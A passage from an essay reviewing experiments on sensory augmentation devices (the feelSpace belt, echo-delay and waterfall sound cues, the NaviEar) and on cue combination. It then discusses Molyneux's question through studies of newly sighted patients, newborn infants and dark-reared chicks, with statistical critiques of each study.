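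The results for distance and building orientation are more interesting because the belt signals neither. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that a constant reference direction helps people fit together parts of a town they have learned separately. Someone who knows two streets well but not how they relate can line them up correctly once she knows which way each one runs. This gives her a better mental map for judging distances as well as directions.

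Performance varied widely within both groups. Some wearers did consistently well, while others did little better than chance. This variation matters because Schmidt and colleagues compared individual trials rather than people. For pointing to buildings, they compared 3,013 attempts by the belt group with 2,912 by the controls, treating each attempt as independent. But the attempts came from 53 people, and someone with a poor sense of direction will make many poor attempts.

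A rough correction is to divide the test statistic $z$ by

$$\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho},$$

where $m$ is the number of trials per person and $\rho$ is the share of the variation that comes from lasting differences between people. The result usually counts as significant if $z$ is above 1.96. By my calculation, $z$ was about 7.8 for pointing to buildings, with about 112 trials per person. If $\rho$ were 0.2, this would shrink to 1.6. For finding routes, with nine trials per person, it would shrink from 2.6 to 1.6.

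I chose 0.2 only as an illustration, and with 0.1 the pointing result would still be significant. The result for knowledge of north would easily remain significant after the correction, and the advantages in judging distances and the direction buildings faced probably would too. The benefit for finding routes is the least certain, which fits the researchers' view that the belt improved knowledge of routes less than knowledge of the town's layout.

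### Was it the belt?

Schmidt and colleagues could not assign people to the two groups at random, because belt wearers had to give up far more time. They put out two separate calls for volunteers, mostly through university mailing lists. People willing to wear a vibrating belt for six weeks may be more interested in navigation or try harder in the tests. The researchers reply that the groups did not differ in the navigation strategies they reported at the start. That is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't show that the groups were equally able or motivated.

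The earlier study by König's team had a better control group, which trained for as long as the wearers and reported being equally motivated, but it found no significant improvement in navigation. The study that did find an improvement compared people who had trained for six weeks with people who hadn't trained at all. Neither study used a sham belt, which would feel like the real one but give no useful information about north.

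Without a sham belt, it is hard to rule out expectation effects. People who volunteer to test a new sense and keep a diary about it may start to notice, or think they notice, what the researchers are looking for. Schmidt and colleagues' weekly questionnaire asked wearers to answer yes or no to "I am developing a new perception of space with the belt" and, if yes, to describe it. The researchers say that participants did not know the hypothesis, but many could have guessed it after several weeks of such questions. R.B.'s early enthusiasm shows how much ratings can depend on hope. But he later became disillusioned and denied that his perception had changed, so wearers don't always report what researchers hope to find.

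The benefits might also come from thinking more about direction, since a belt that buzzes all day constantly reminds the wearer to notice which way a street runs. One of König and colleagues' control participants said that compass directions could become part of how they perceived space, but only with a lot of deliberate concentration. The belt may therefore produce a similar change with less effort. Paying attention to navigation generally did not have the same effect on the controls, but they had no steady source of information about north.

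In the published reviews of Schmidt and colleagues' paper, one reviewer asked whether indicating north another way, such as with a symbol, would have worked as well. The reviewer also recommended giving both groups belts and the same training, but only one group a working signal. Schmidt and colleagues replied that in earlier studies, people who trained with the belt for a similar period had not navigated significantly better than controls who did the same training without it. Using the belt in a virtual town without first training in everyday life had not significantly improved pointing either. They concluded that the combination was enough to improve navigation, but they had not shown that every part was necessary.

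This reply doesn't address the reviewer's question about other ways of indicating north. The earlier studies differed in other ways, and in at least one, people had too little time in the virtual town to do better than chance, so even a useful belt might have shown no benefit.

A sham belt could shift its buzz correctly as the wearer turns but reset its "north" to a random direction every few minutes. It would feel the same and draw just as much attention to the waist, but would not help the wearer build a mental map. Some wearers would probably notice that the same street felt different from day to day, so a third group could carry an accurate compass on a phone, with regular reminders to check it.

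If the phone group learned a new town as well as the belt group, the benefit would come from knowing where north is and paying attention to it. If the belt group did better, particularly while busy with another task, continuously feeling the direction would seem to add a further benefit. Even then, the belt might only be a very convenient compass. Witzel and colleagues, who describe the belt findings as mixed, therefore built a test that uses a compass signal people hear and does not rely on wearers' descriptions.

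## Do new signals become automatic and combine with the natural senses?

A hopeful belt wearer can easily report on a questionnaire that her perception of space has changed. It is much harder for her to make more precise judgements than her best single sense allows, or to be misled by a false signal in just the way the experimenters predicted. Cue combination and automaticity are therefore harder to fake than a questionnaire answer, though not impossible.

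Tests of automaticity, such as rotating the code or playing a false signal, show whether people process the signal involuntarily. A wearer could fake this effect by slowing down on purpose, but she would have to guess what the experimenters expected. To test for cue combination, experimenters measure how much her answers vary when she has the old cue, the new cue or both. She could fake a benefit only by answering carelessly when she had a single cue.

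### How much should a second cue help?

Suppose someone judges a distance by sight with a typical error (a standard deviation) of 3 centimetres, and by a newly learned sound with a typical error of 4. If the errors are independent and neither cue is biased, she should weight each cue by its reliability, which is one divided by its variance:

$$w_1 = \frac{1/\sigma_1^2}{1/\sigma_1^2 + 1/\sigma_2^2} = \frac{\sigma_2^2}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}, \qquad w_2 = 1 - w_1.$$

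Here the variances are 9 and 16, so sight gets a weight of 16/25, or 0.64, and the sound gets 0.36. If sight indicates 100 centimetres and the sound indicates 110, her best estimate is 103.6. The variance of such an average is $w_1^2\sigma_1^2 + w_2^2\sigma_2^2$, which with these weights simplifies to the standard formula for cue combination:

$$\sigma_c^2 = \frac{9 \times 16}{9 + 16} = 5.76.$$

The square root is 2.4, so her typical error falls from 3 centimetres with sight alone to 2.4 with both cues. If she switched at random between the cues, using each half the time, it would be about 3.5.

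A plain average that ignores reliability would give an error of 2.5 centimetres, which is almost as good. A gain in precision is therefore evidence that she uses both cues at once, but not that she weights them by reliability. To test the weighting, experimenters make one cue worse. If fog doubled her visual error to 6 centimetres, the weight on sight should fall to 0.31. If she kept the old weights, her error would be 4.1 centimetres, slightly worse than using the sound alone.

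The benefit is also small when one cue is much noisier than the other. Combining two equally good cues can reduce the typical error by 29%, but if one is twice as noisy as the other, the best possible reduction is 11%, which an experiment can easily miss.

### Listening for a hidden whale

Negen and colleagues hid a cartoon whale in a virtual sea, 10 to 35 metres from the participant. Twelve adults heard a click and then a copy of it, delayed by the time a real sound would take to reach the whale and return. The delay ranged from about 57 milliseconds at 10 metres to 200 milliseconds at 35 metres. Unlike a real echo, the copy did not get fainter with distance, so the delay was the only clue to how far away the whale was.

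Participants trained with the sound in two sessions of about an hour each. They began by choosing between the nearest and farthest points and worked up to pointing anywhere along the line. After each answer, the whale surfaced to show where it had been. Twelve other people who tried the task without training or feedback did worse than they would have by always pointing at the middle, so using the sound was a new skill.

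The visual cue was a patch of 256 bubbles on the water, widest where the whale was most likely to be. In the third session, the variance of people's answers was 17% lower with both cues than with the better cue alone. In the fourth, the clicks had a new pitch and participants got no feedback on trials that used them, but the reduction was 20%. In the last session, Negen and colleagues made the bubbles more reliable for half the participants and less reliable for the others. The reduction was 11%. All twelve people changed the weight they gave to vision in the right direction, although they got no feedback when both cues were present, and they could not have done this by memorising a fixed rule.

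Across the three sessions, having both cues lowered the variance by 16%, whereas perfect weighting would have lowered it by about 38%. Typical error fell by about 8%, out of a possible 21%. Negen and colleagues suggest that participants may not yet have learned exactly how reliable the sound was, or may not have been fully convinced that both cues came from the same whale.

Even so, two hours of training were enough for these adults, which contradicts some models of how the senses learn to work together. Children under about ten generally don't combine cues in this way. In these models, the delay occurs because each pair of cues needs about ten years of experience, which would be discouraging for anyone who gains a sensory channel late, including people who first see after cataract surgery. Negen and colleagues instead propose that people get better at learning to combine cues as they grow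 up.

Participants could still have averaged the two cues deliberately, since they had no time limit and the bubbles stayed on the water while they answered. The same team's later experiment, in which participants did a memory task at the same time, makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, because people may be able to compromise between two cues with little effort.

Negen and colleagues think people need feedback to learn how much to trust a new signal. An earlier study of the feelSpace belt found no gain in precision when people could use both the belt and their inner ears to judge how far they had turned. Nobody told them how well they were doing, and they seemed to rely on whichever cue they felt was more accurate.

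### Can people combine arbitrary cues?

In *Newly learned novel cues to location are combined with familiar cues*, Aston, Beierholm and Nardini (2022) tested cues that had no natural connection with what they signalled, unlike echoes, which are naturally connected with distance. Participants had to find an octopus hidden somewhere along the width of a computer screen. One group of ten learned that the colour of some lines, from pink to green, indicated its position from left to right. Three other groups of ten learned to use the angle between two lines, the shape of an oval or the height of a bar. Everyone also had a familiar cue, a loose cloud of eight marks whose centre was the best guess of the octopus's position.

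Each person did three sessions of about an hour and a half. In the first, only the colour group was significantly more precise with both cues than with the better one alone. The angle and shape groups also showed this benefit by the second session, and the height group by the third. In that third session, 35 of the 40 people did better with both cues.

The colour and height groups' final scores did not differ significantly from the best possible, while the angle and shape groups fell short. But this contrast is not clear-cut, because seven of the ten people in each of the colour, height and shape groups did worse than perfect weighting would predict. With so few people, the lack of a significant shortfall is not good evidence that the colour and height groups performed optimally.

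In a second experiment, Aston and colleagues tested whether two new cues could combine with each other. Ten people learned colour and angle, and ten others learned colour and shape. After three sessions, one pair of cues improved precision and the other did not. An earlier conference report, *Learning and combining novel perceptual cues* (Aston, Nardini and Beierholm, 2019), described even the benefit of adding a new cue to a familiar one as unreliable, and said that teaching people a second new cue could easily remove it. This matters for the design of devices that send several new signals at once.

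### A larger test with less training

The largest of these studies, *Learning new perceptual skills* (Scheller, Aston and colleagues, 2026), casts some doubt on how quickly people combine a new cue with an old one. It tested 78 adults after about an hour of training. Participants saw a square twice and said whether it was nearer or farther away the second time. They could judge its depth from its size, the slight difference between the two eyes' views, or the pitch of a sound. Some learned that a higher pitch meant farther away, and others learned the reverse.

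With the two familiar visual cues, 52 of 70 people were more precise than with the better cue alone, and the group did about as well as the formula predicts. With the new sound and the difference between the eyes' views, only 31 of 63 benefited, and the group showed no significant gain.

Scheller and colleagues conclude that some people combine a new cue early and others don't. There may well be people who do so early, but this study doesn't identify them with much confidence. If everyone had relied only on the better cue, random variation would have made roughly half of them look slightly better with both. The researchers reply that a person's benefit was fairly consistent between two sessions. But they estimate that lasting differences between people accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in benefit from the new cue, and one of the two significance tests narrowly missed the usual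 threshold. They also warn that the statistical model behind the estimate often failed to run properly.

Most participants adjusted to the reliability of the new cue. When the researchers added noise to the difference between the eyes' views, 50 of 55 people relied more on the sound. When they reversed the relationship between pitch and depth, 50 of 59 became less precise. Scheller and colleagues point out that people could produce both results by switching between cues. Someone who follows the sound more often when the visual cue gets worse will seem, on average, to give the sound more weight, even if she never uses both cues at once. The changes in weighting that Negen and colleagues found are convincing mainly because precision also improved.

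Differences in training may explain why the studies disagree. Scheller's participants had about half as much practice before testing as Negen's, and Aston's height group showed no benefit until its third session. Chance may also play a part, since small studies are more likely to produce flukes, although Negen and colleagues repeated their main result with a different signal and Aston and colleagues found a benefit in four separate groups. The results suggest that adults often need more than an hour of practice with feedback to combine a new cue with an old one, and that several hours are often enough.

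### A waterfall in the north

A new signal can also change how a person interprets an old one, which is called recalibration. *Merging familiar and new senses to perceive and act in space* lists accurate calibration, appropriate weighting and effortless processing as separate challenges in learning a new sensory skill. A person could therefore manage one without the others.

Schumann and O'Regan (2017), in *Sensory augmentation*, studied recalibration with headphones that contained a compass and played the sound of a waterfall. The head, shoulders and outer ears filter a real sound differently depending on where it comes from. The software imitated this filtering so that the waterfall seemed to stay in the north when the wearer turned her head.

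The researchers then made the signal wrong on purpose. As blindfolded participants turned on a motorised chair, the waterfall sound moved around them either half as far as it should have or twice as far. In the first experiment, every practice turn was 180 degrees, but it sounded like 90 degrees to one group and a full circle to the other. Before and after training, which lasted up to 45 minutes, participants heard only white noise while the chair turned them, and used a pointer to show how far they thought they had turned.

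People judged turns to be smaller than before after training with the reduced signal, and larger after training with the exaggerated one. The waterfall was off during these tests, so they could not have been following it.

Participants in the first experiment might have judged the turns by counting seconds, so Schumann and O'Regan varied the speed of the turns in a second experiment with fifteen people. They also cut the training to 25 minutes. After training with the reduced signal, people's estimates rose by 41 degrees less for every extra 100 degrees of real rotation than they had before training. After the exaggerated signal, they rose by 27 degrees more. Much of the change remained at the second session, typically five days later.

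This is the strongest evidence in these studies that a device can alter one of the natural senses. A questionnaire about a new feeling of north would probably have missed it. But participants may have learned to describe their turns differently without feeling them differently. In the second experiment, they practised turning until they faced a named compass direction according to the waterfall. Someone who learns that a long turn counts as "north to east" might later set the pointer to a quarter-turn even if the turn feels just as long as before. A test that didn't ask for an angle, such as having people turn until they felt they were facing the way they started, would help distinguish the two explanations.

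Schumann and O'Regan didn't test whether the waterfall sound made people's judgements more precise, so the experiment shows recalibration but not cue combination. Some participants in the first experiment were co-authors who knew what to expect.

### Five days with the NaviEar

Witzel and colleagues, including Schumann and O'Regan, took the idea outdoors. Their device, the NaviEar, plays a bubbling sound through headphones that leave the ears uncovered. It uses the same principle as sailors who judge where the wind is coming from by how loud it is in each ear. When the wearer faces north, both sides play at full volume. As she turns east, the right side fades to silence, and as she continues towards south, the left side fades too.

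Ten people, one of them an author, trained while walking around Paris, usually for eight sessions of 45 minutes to an hour. They pointed their heads in named directions, matched sounds to directions and sketched street junctions. They became faster at all four scored tasks and more accurate at three, so they had clearly learned to use the device.

The evidence that they used it automatically was much weaker. When the researchers rotated the code after training, people were significantly slower at naming the direction a sound stood for, but not at pointing to it. They did not make significantly more errors in either task.

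In another test, the sound changed too slowly and then too quickly during part of a walk, so that it was correct again by the end. Someone who had absorbed the link between turning and sound should notice this. In judging whether the sound had been distorted, participants were right 55% of the time before training and 62% afterwards, compared with 50% for guessing.

The researchers also asked blindfolded people to walk 18 steps in a straight line. They veered less with the NaviEar on, but this benefit did not grow with training. The lack of growth is weak evidence about whether the signal became automatic, because people can walk straighter just by keeping the sound the same, which they can do on the first day.

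Witzel and colleagues based their negative conclusion on these weak effects. With only ten people, they could have missed a modest effect, but automaticity as strong as that of ordinary hearing should have been easier to detect.

### Does it help to imitate a natural signal?

The waterfall changed people's judgements within 45 minutes, whereas several hours with the NaviEar had little measurable effect. Schumann and O'Regan would expect a close imitation of natural sound to work faster. The brain already uses the way the ears filter sound to work out its direction, and predicts how that direction should shift when the head moves. A listener can therefore hear that the waterfall is on her left without learning a code. She only needs to treat it as a fixed landmark, and most participants said they heard it that way immediately.

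The belt's wearer has more to learn. She has to connect points on her waist with directions in the world and, because the signal depends on the position of her torso, allow for the way her head is turned. The buzz may also lag behind the movement that caused it, because small motors take time to start. In Briscoe's terms, the prior probability that a vibration has a distant source is also very low, whereas most sounds do come from a distance.

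The NaviEar falls in between. It moves with the head and uses hearing, but only the volume changes, and real sounds don't disappear when people turn their backs on them. This may be why it had less effect, but the two experiments also measured different things. Schumann and O'Regan looked for a shift in judgements after exposure to a misleading signal, whereas Witzel and colleagues mostly looked for signs that people had come to use an accurate signal involuntarily, so the waterfall might have done just as badly on their tests.

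An arbitrary code does not prevent cue combination. Negen and colleagues repeated their experiment with a motor on the wrist that vibrated more strongly when the whale was farther away. People were again more precise with both cues, and 11 of 12 changed the weights they gave the cues in the right direction. Aston's participants did much the same with colours and angles. Imitating a natural signal could still matter for recalibrating an existing sense, but neither study tested this.

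Schumann and O'Regan had no comparison group with an arbitrary code, so they could not show that the imitation made the difference. They could repeat the chair experiment with one group hearing the waterfall, another hearing a tone whose pitch indicated direction, and a third wearing a belt, all with the same misleading turns and amount of practice. If only the waterfall group changed its judgements once the signal was off, that would be strong evidence that the imitation mattered.

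Even then, imitation would give the user new information through a kind of percept she already had, rather than create a new one. When the device makes a woman hear a waterfall to the north, she perceives the direction of a sound, as she has done all her life.

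## Can newly sighted people recognise by sight what they know by touch?

Someone who hears a waterfall in the north gets new information through a familiar kind of percept. A person born blind who gains sight through surgery is in nearly the opposite position, because seeing is new to her but she already knows the shape of a cup from touch.

On 7 July 1688, the Irish scientist and politician William Molyneux wrote to the philosopher John Locke to ask what a newly sighted person would recognise. Molyneux was interested in optics, and his wife had lost her sight in the first year of their marriage, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Molyneux's Problem*. Locke never replied. Molyneux asked again in 1693, when the two were on friendly terms, and Locke included the question in the 1694 edition of his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*.

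Suppose a man born blind has learned to tell a cube from a sphere by touch, where both are made of the same metal and are about the same size. He then gains his sight and sees the two objects on a table. Can he tell which is which before he touches them? If he can, he shows cross-modal transfer, which means recognising through one sense what he learned through another.

### Why philosophers disagreed

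Molyneux himself answered no. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Molyneux's Question*, he thought the man would not at first recognise the corner he saw as the one he had felt, and would need time and experience to learn which look went with which feel.

Locke agreed, although he believed that people get the idea of shape through both sight and touch. His answer makes more sense if he thought that sight alone does not show anything as solid. A man who saw only a flat, shaded disc would have little reason to connect it with the ball he had held.

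George Berkeley also answered no, but for a more radical reason. He argued in 1709 that sight and touch have no ideas in common. He thought the square we see and the square we feel are different things that share a name, and that we learn only from experience that they go together. Locke thought the man would have to discover a real connection between how a cube looks and how it feels, whereas Berkeley thought the connection was arbitrary.

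Gottfried Leibniz answered yes, because he thought the man could work out which object was which. The look and feel of a cube share a structure, since its corners can be both seen and felt, while a sphere has none. If the man knows that one of the objects is the cube, he can reason that it must be the one with corners.

Leibniz therefore gave the man time to think, while other philosophers wanted an immediate answer. They also disagreed about other rules of the test, including whether he was allowed to walk around the table and whether anyone had told him what was on it.

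Schwenkler's *Do things look the way they feel?* offers two comparisons that help explain Molyneux's question. Anyone who can tell which of two tones lasts longer can also compare the length of a tone with that of a flash, apparently without having to learn how. But you can't tell how a banana tastes from its look alone. Molyneux's question is whether shape is more like duration or taste in this respect.

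At first, philosophers treated the question as a thought experiment, because they believed nobody born blind could gain sight. In 1728, the surgeon William Cheselden described removing the cataracts of a 13-year-old boy, who could not at first recognise anything by its shape. Voltaire and others thought this confirmed Berkeley's theory, but Diderot and La Mettrie objected that the boy's eyes might not have been working properly yet, and that Cheselden might have asked leading questions. Critics have raised versions of the first objection against almost every later test.

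### Five patients in India

Doctors in rich countries usually treat curable blindness in infancy, so few people there could take Molyneux's test. In India, many children with treatable cataracts never get an operation. Pawan Sinha of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology set up Project Prakash there in 2003 to treat them and study how they learn to see. In 2011, Richard Held, Sinha and colleagues published the best-known attempt to answer Molyneux's question, a study that tested five of the project's patients.

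The patients were four boys and a girl, aged 8 to 17. The boys had been born with dense cataracts in both eyes, and the girl with clouded corneas. Before surgery, all five could tell light from dark, and two could also tell where a bright light was coming from, but none could distinguish shapes. The surgeons gave the boys artificial lenses and the girl a new cornea.

Within 48 hours of the operation on the first eye, Held and colleagues tested each patient with 20 pairs of objects from a children's building set. The patient felt or saw one object and then had to pick it out from a pair. The objects were about 3 to 11 centimetres wide (6 to 20 degrees of visual angle from 30 centimetres away). At that distance, the patients could make out details of about 1 to 3 millimetres, so the objects were easily large enough for them to see. The objects were shown against a plain white background to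 make them easy to separate from their surroundings.

When patients felt the first object and then chose by touch, they were right 98% of the time, so they understood the task and could feel the differences. When they saw the first object and then chose by sight, they were right 92% of the time. But when they felt the first object and then chose by sight, they were right 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

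With 20 two-way choices, the probability that someone who is only guessing gets at least 15 right is

$$P(X \ge 15) = \sum_{k=15}^{20}\binom{20}{k}\frac{1}{2^{20}} = \frac{21{,}700}{1{,}048{,}576} \approx 0.021.$$

The probability of getting at least 14 right by guessing is 0.058, so a patient needed at least 15 correct answers to do significantly better than chance. The significance levels that Held and colleagues report imply that no patient got more than 13 right in the touch-to-vision test.

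A patient with a real but modest ability to match across the senses could easily have missed this threshold:

| Patient's true rate of success | Chance of scoring at least 15 out of 20 |
|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 2% |
| 60% | 13% |
| 70% | 42% |
| 80% | 80% |
| 90% | 99% |

Together, the patients got about 58 out of 100 answers right, and people who were guessing would do at least that well about 7% of the time. If the answers are treated as independent, the data are compatible with a true average anywhere from about 48% to 68%. The experiment therefore can't rule out a weak link between touch and sight that is present from the start. But it does show that the patients were far worse at matching across the two senses than within either one.

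Held and colleagues later retested three of the patients with new objects of a similar kind. The patients had received no training in the meantime, but all three scored significantly above chance, averaging about 80%. Schwenkler says this improvement came within five days, but the dates in the paper show that only one patient was retested that soon. The second waited seven days and the third about four and a half months.

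Held and colleagues concluded that the answer to Molyneux's question is "likely negative". They thought the rapid improvement meant that much of the necessary brain circuitry might already have been in place. They also suggested that a learned link between look and feel could be better than a fixed one, because a child's hands grow and her eyesight sharpens, so a link that was accurate at birth might soon need correcting.

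### Could the patients see the shapes?

Schwenkler (2012), in *On the matching of seen and felt shape by newly sighted subjects*, argues that the patients may have failed only because they could not yet see the objects' three-dimensional shapes. The vision-to-vision test was meant to exclude this possibility, but the patients could have passed it without seeing shape in depth. The objects stood still and faced the same way each time, so a patient could match two views by their outline, shadows or general appearance.

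None of this would help in the touch-to-vision test. The patient had felt the object from several sides at once, and then had to find it by looking at the side that faced her. Held and colleagues allowed seated patients to move their heads, but did not record how much they moved.

Schwenkler supports his objection with an earlier study by Sinha's group. Ostrovsky and colleagues (2009) showed three patients pictures of shaded cubes and pyramids between two weeks and three months after surgery. The patients mistook each face of a cube for a separate object. If people still saw a cube this way after several weeks, Held's patients are unlikely to have seen more complicated shapes as solid objects after two days.

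Held and colleagues had already considered a related explanation for the later improvement, that the patients had quickly learned to see in three dimensions and could then make the match. They thought this unlikely because the research on shaded cubes suggested that such learning takes months. They preferred the idea that patients had learned to connect flat features, such as corners and curved edges, with what they felt. They acknowledged that patients who could see in three dimensions from the start might have transferred their knowledge from touch to sight immediately.

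Schwenkler replies that they may be right about the improvement but have overlooked what the same research implies about the original failure. This criticism is fair, but accepting their account of the improvement weakens his own explanation. If two patients could pass the test after five and seven days without seeing solid shapes, then passing did not require seeing them. The patients could match objects by sight on the second day, so they presumably saw some corners and curves then too, yet these features did not remind them of what they had felt. This is close to what Molyneux predicted about the corner of the cube. But their sight may also have improved during those few days in ways that the vision-to-vision test, where they already scored 92%, could not detect.

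To improve the experiment, Schwenkler suggests first checking that patients can recognise an object by sight after it has turned to a new angle. Researchers could also put the objects on a rotating platform or let patients move around them, because movement seems to help newly sighted people see depth. A man known as M.M., who lost his sight at three and regained it forty years later, described a still drawing of a cube as "a square with lines", but immediately saw a cube when the drawing moved as a solid cube would.

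Simpler shapes might also help, but Schwenkler describes problems with them in *Molyneux's Question Within and Across the Senses*. Someone could tell a square from a circle by noticing that only one outline has abrupt changes, without perceiving either shape. Flat shapes are also hard to recognise by touch. People can trace a raised drawing of an object for several minutes without recognising it. Kevin Connolly has replied that a few very simple flat shapes would be easy enough to feel, but those are also the easiest to tell apart by a crude cue.

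Another difficulty is that patients may need weeks to learn to see well enough for a fair test. During those weeks they will be picking things up and looking at them, which gives them plenty of opportunity to learn how seen shapes feel. Schwenkler therefore doubts that any single experiment with such patients will satisfy philosophers. He suspects that anyone who could recognise a shape by sight from different angles could also match it to a shape she had felt, but Held's experiment did not test this.

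### Better results a few days after surgery

Two later studies found success soon after surgery. *Rapid Integration of Tactile and Visual Information by a Newly Sighted Child* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2016) studied one child, and its co-authors included Yuri Ostrovsky, who had also worked on Held's experiment. In *Testing geometry and 3D perception in children following vision restoring cataract-removal surgery*, Maimon, Netzer and colleagues (2023) report that the child could match touch with sight less than two days after cataract surgery, and that Chen and colleagues concluded that the connection between the senses is "prearranged". Held's five patients had failed when tested about as soon after surgery. The child may have learned faster, had an easier test or had better sight, but it is hard to know from only one child.

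Maimon and colleagues gave a touch-to-vision test to three boys at a hospital in Ethiopia, four to six days after surgery. Each boy felt a wooden block inside an opaque bag and then pointed to the matching shape, choosing between two blocks on a table or two pictures on a screen. Two of the boys, aged 11 and 13, had been born with cataracts in both eyes, and each got nine out of ten right. Someone who was guessing would do that well about 1% of the time, so these two could almost certainly match what they saw with what they had felt.

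The third boy, aged 14, got only six out of ten. He had been born with a cataract in one eye but had normal sight in the other, so he should have had years of practice at seeing what he touched. Yet he did worse than the boys who had just gained sight. The most likely explanation is that ten trials are too few to measure anyone's ability precisely. A person who is right 80% of the time will score six or less in about one in eight such tests.

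It is also unclear how much the two successful boys had seen before surgery. Both could at least detect a moving hand, whereas Held's patients could only detect light. One boy had normal acuity in one eye five days after his operation, which would be remarkable after eleven years of blindness. The researchers relied on parents for the medical histories and did not test the boys before surgery or immediately afterwards.

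Maimon and colleagues think surgery uncovered connections between sight and touch that already existed, because the boys succeeded too soon to have built them from nothing in a few days. But a newly sighted child gets a lot of practice in a few days. Every time he reaches for a cup or looks at his own hands, he sees and feels an edge at the same moment. Some adults in the cue-combination experiments learned to use an arbitrary new signal alongside vision after a few hours, so four days could be enough to learn how corners look. The boys' results fit Held's finding of improvement within a week, and they don't show whether the boys would have succeeded when they first opened their eyes.

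The study does offer some evidence about Schwenkler's objection. The two boys showed no sign of binocular depth perception, which comes from combining the slightly different views of the two eyes. Maimon and colleagues infer that the boys matched the shapes without seeing them in three dimensions. This inference is too strong, because people can also see depth with one eye, for instance from shading or perspective. The boys were susceptible to an illusion that depends on perspective, so they may have seen some depth in the blocks.

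Even an immediate success could come from reasoning. A clever boy shown two blocks could work out that he had felt a sharp point and that only one of the blocks has one. Leibniz would have counted that as a success. *Investigating what felt shapes look like* explains that on the usual modern reading of the question, the newly sighted person must recognise the shapes from how they look, not by inference. To test for such reasoning, researchers could limit the time for each answer or ask patients to name a single shape without an alternative to compare it with.

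### Newborn babies and chicks hatched in the dark

Newborn babies could provide evidence without the effects of years of blindness. *What do We Know about Neonatal Cognition?* points out that if a newborn recognises by sight an object she has only held, she probably hasn't had to learn the connection between touch and sight. In 2003, Streri and Gentaz gave twelve babies, aged about two and a half days on average, an object to hold without seeing it. When later shown that object beside a new one, the babies looked longer at the new one. Twelve other babies who had not held anything looked at both equally.

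This gives some support to the answer yes, but an earlier result of the same kind is in doubt. In 1979, Meltzoff and Borton reported that month-old babies looked longer at whichever of two dummies, one smooth and one knobbly, they had just sucked. In 1999, Maurer and colleagues repeated the experiment and found no such preference. Also, even two-day-old babies have had many hours to see and touch things.

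In *First-sight recognition of touched objects shows that chicks can solve Molyneux's problem*, Versace, Freeland and Emmerson (2024) avoided this difficulty by hatching chicks in complete darkness. Chicks can see and walk within hours of hatching, and a day without light does not harm their sight. They also tend to approach whatever they first became familiar with, so researchers can test what they recognise without training them.

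Each chick spent at least 24 hours in the dark with wooden cubes 5 centimetres wide. Some chicks had smooth cubes, and others had cubes with twelve metal bolts sticking out of the sides. Infrared recordings of other chicks in the same conditions showed that they spent about 59% of their time touching the cubes. The researchers then put each chick in a lit arena with a smooth cube in one corner and a bumpy one in another. A mesh kept the chick from touching the cubes, which turned slowly so that it could see every side. A box with bolts on it stood behind the smooth cube so that the chick could not choose between the cubes just by the presence of metal.

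Of 103 chicks, 72 approached at least one corner within six minutes. Those that had lived with smooth cubes spent 61% of their time near the cubes beside the smooth one, compared with 45% for those that had lived with bumpy cubes. The difference was already significant in the first minute. Since these chicks had never seen anything before, they cannot have learned from experience how bumps look.

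This is good evidence that an animal's brain can connect touch with sight before the animal has had a chance to learn the connection. But it doesn't fully solve Molyneux's problem, even for chicks. Both objects were cubes, so the chicks only had to tell smooth from bumpy, which they could do without perceiving the overall shape of either. Schwenkler's worry about simple shapes applies here, because a chick might respond to a crude cue such as how often a surface changes, whether it feels the changes or sees them. A test with smooth cubes and smooth spheres would be closer to the original question. Even if chicks passed that test, the result might not apply to people, whose senses are much less mature at birth.

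Researchers could also do an experiment with dark-reared chicks that would be unethical with children. After the touching phase, they could let some of the chicks look at objects for a day without touching them. If those chicks came to see well enough to recognise shapes from different angles, and could then match by sight the shapes they had felt, Schwenkler's guess would be right, at least for chicks.

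### Which question would the answer settle?

Green (2024), in *Newly Sighted Perceivers and the Relation Between Sight and Touch*, argues that a result with newly sighted patients can't explain how people with ordinary sight recognise a shape across the senses, as philosophers often hope it will. He starts with what philosophers call a rational connection between sight and touch. When you see a square tile and then feel it with your eyes shut, the two experiences are rationally connected if, after thinking carefully about them, you can't coherently doubt that the shape you see is the same as the shape you feel.

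The philosopher Gareth Evans pointed out in 1985 that recognition alone does not show that the connection is rational. Suppose a newly sighted woman looks at a square for the first time, and a memory of how squares feel comes to mind. She correctly guesses that it is a square, but she could still sensibly wonder whether it has the shape she remembers feeling. Her brain might link the two experiences without giving her any reason to think they are about the same property. A link of this kind could explain the chicks' behaviour.

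Green asks whether ordinary sighted people's experiences of shape through sight and touch are rationally connected. He separates this from the question of whether such a connection must exist in every possible being that perceives shape through both senses. He thinks newly sighted patients tell us little about the first question, because their perceptions of shape may be very different from other people's.

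He supports this with an experiment by Lacey and colleagues (2007). Sighted people studied four objects made of blocks, either by looking or by touching, and then had to identify one of them. When they used the same sense both times, they did better if the object was in its original orientation than if it had been rotated. When they switched senses, rotation made no difference. This suggests that sighted people compare seen and felt shapes using a representation that does not depend on viewpoint, which the brain probably forms at a late stage of processing. Late surgery often leaves lasting problems with this sort of processing, so newly sighted people may lack the representation that other people use to match what they see with what they have touched.

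People who have just gained sight may also have a different sense of touch from people who have always been able to see. Blindfolded sighted people recognise a triangle by touch faster when its base is horizontal, as they do by sight, but people born blind are equally fast whichever way it points. Years of seeing therefore seem to change how people feel shapes.

Testing something as simple as an edge would not solve the problem. Sighted people automatically distinguish the edge of an object from the edge of a shadow, but the newly sighted patients in Ostrovsky's experiment had not learned to do this. They could detect the boundary between light and dark on a ball, but they treated the dark side as a separate object.

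These differences affect how much philosophers can conclude from Held's results. Even if a perfect version of the experiment showed that newly sighted people fail, the experiences of ordinary sighted people might still be rationally connected. But Molyneux asked only what a newly sighted man could do, and Green's argument doesn't make the answer less interesting.

Newly sighted patients could be more useful for the second issue, because a single clear counterexample would settle it. If a patient saw a square clearly, felt the same square, thought carefully about its shape and could still coherently doubt that the two experiences showed her the same property, the connection would not be necessary for every perceiver. Held's patients don't provide such a case, since it is uncertain how well they saw the shapes. Some philosophers think a counterexample would also help decide whether the character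 of an experience depends on the properties a person perceives or on what happens in her brain, but Green argues that it would not.

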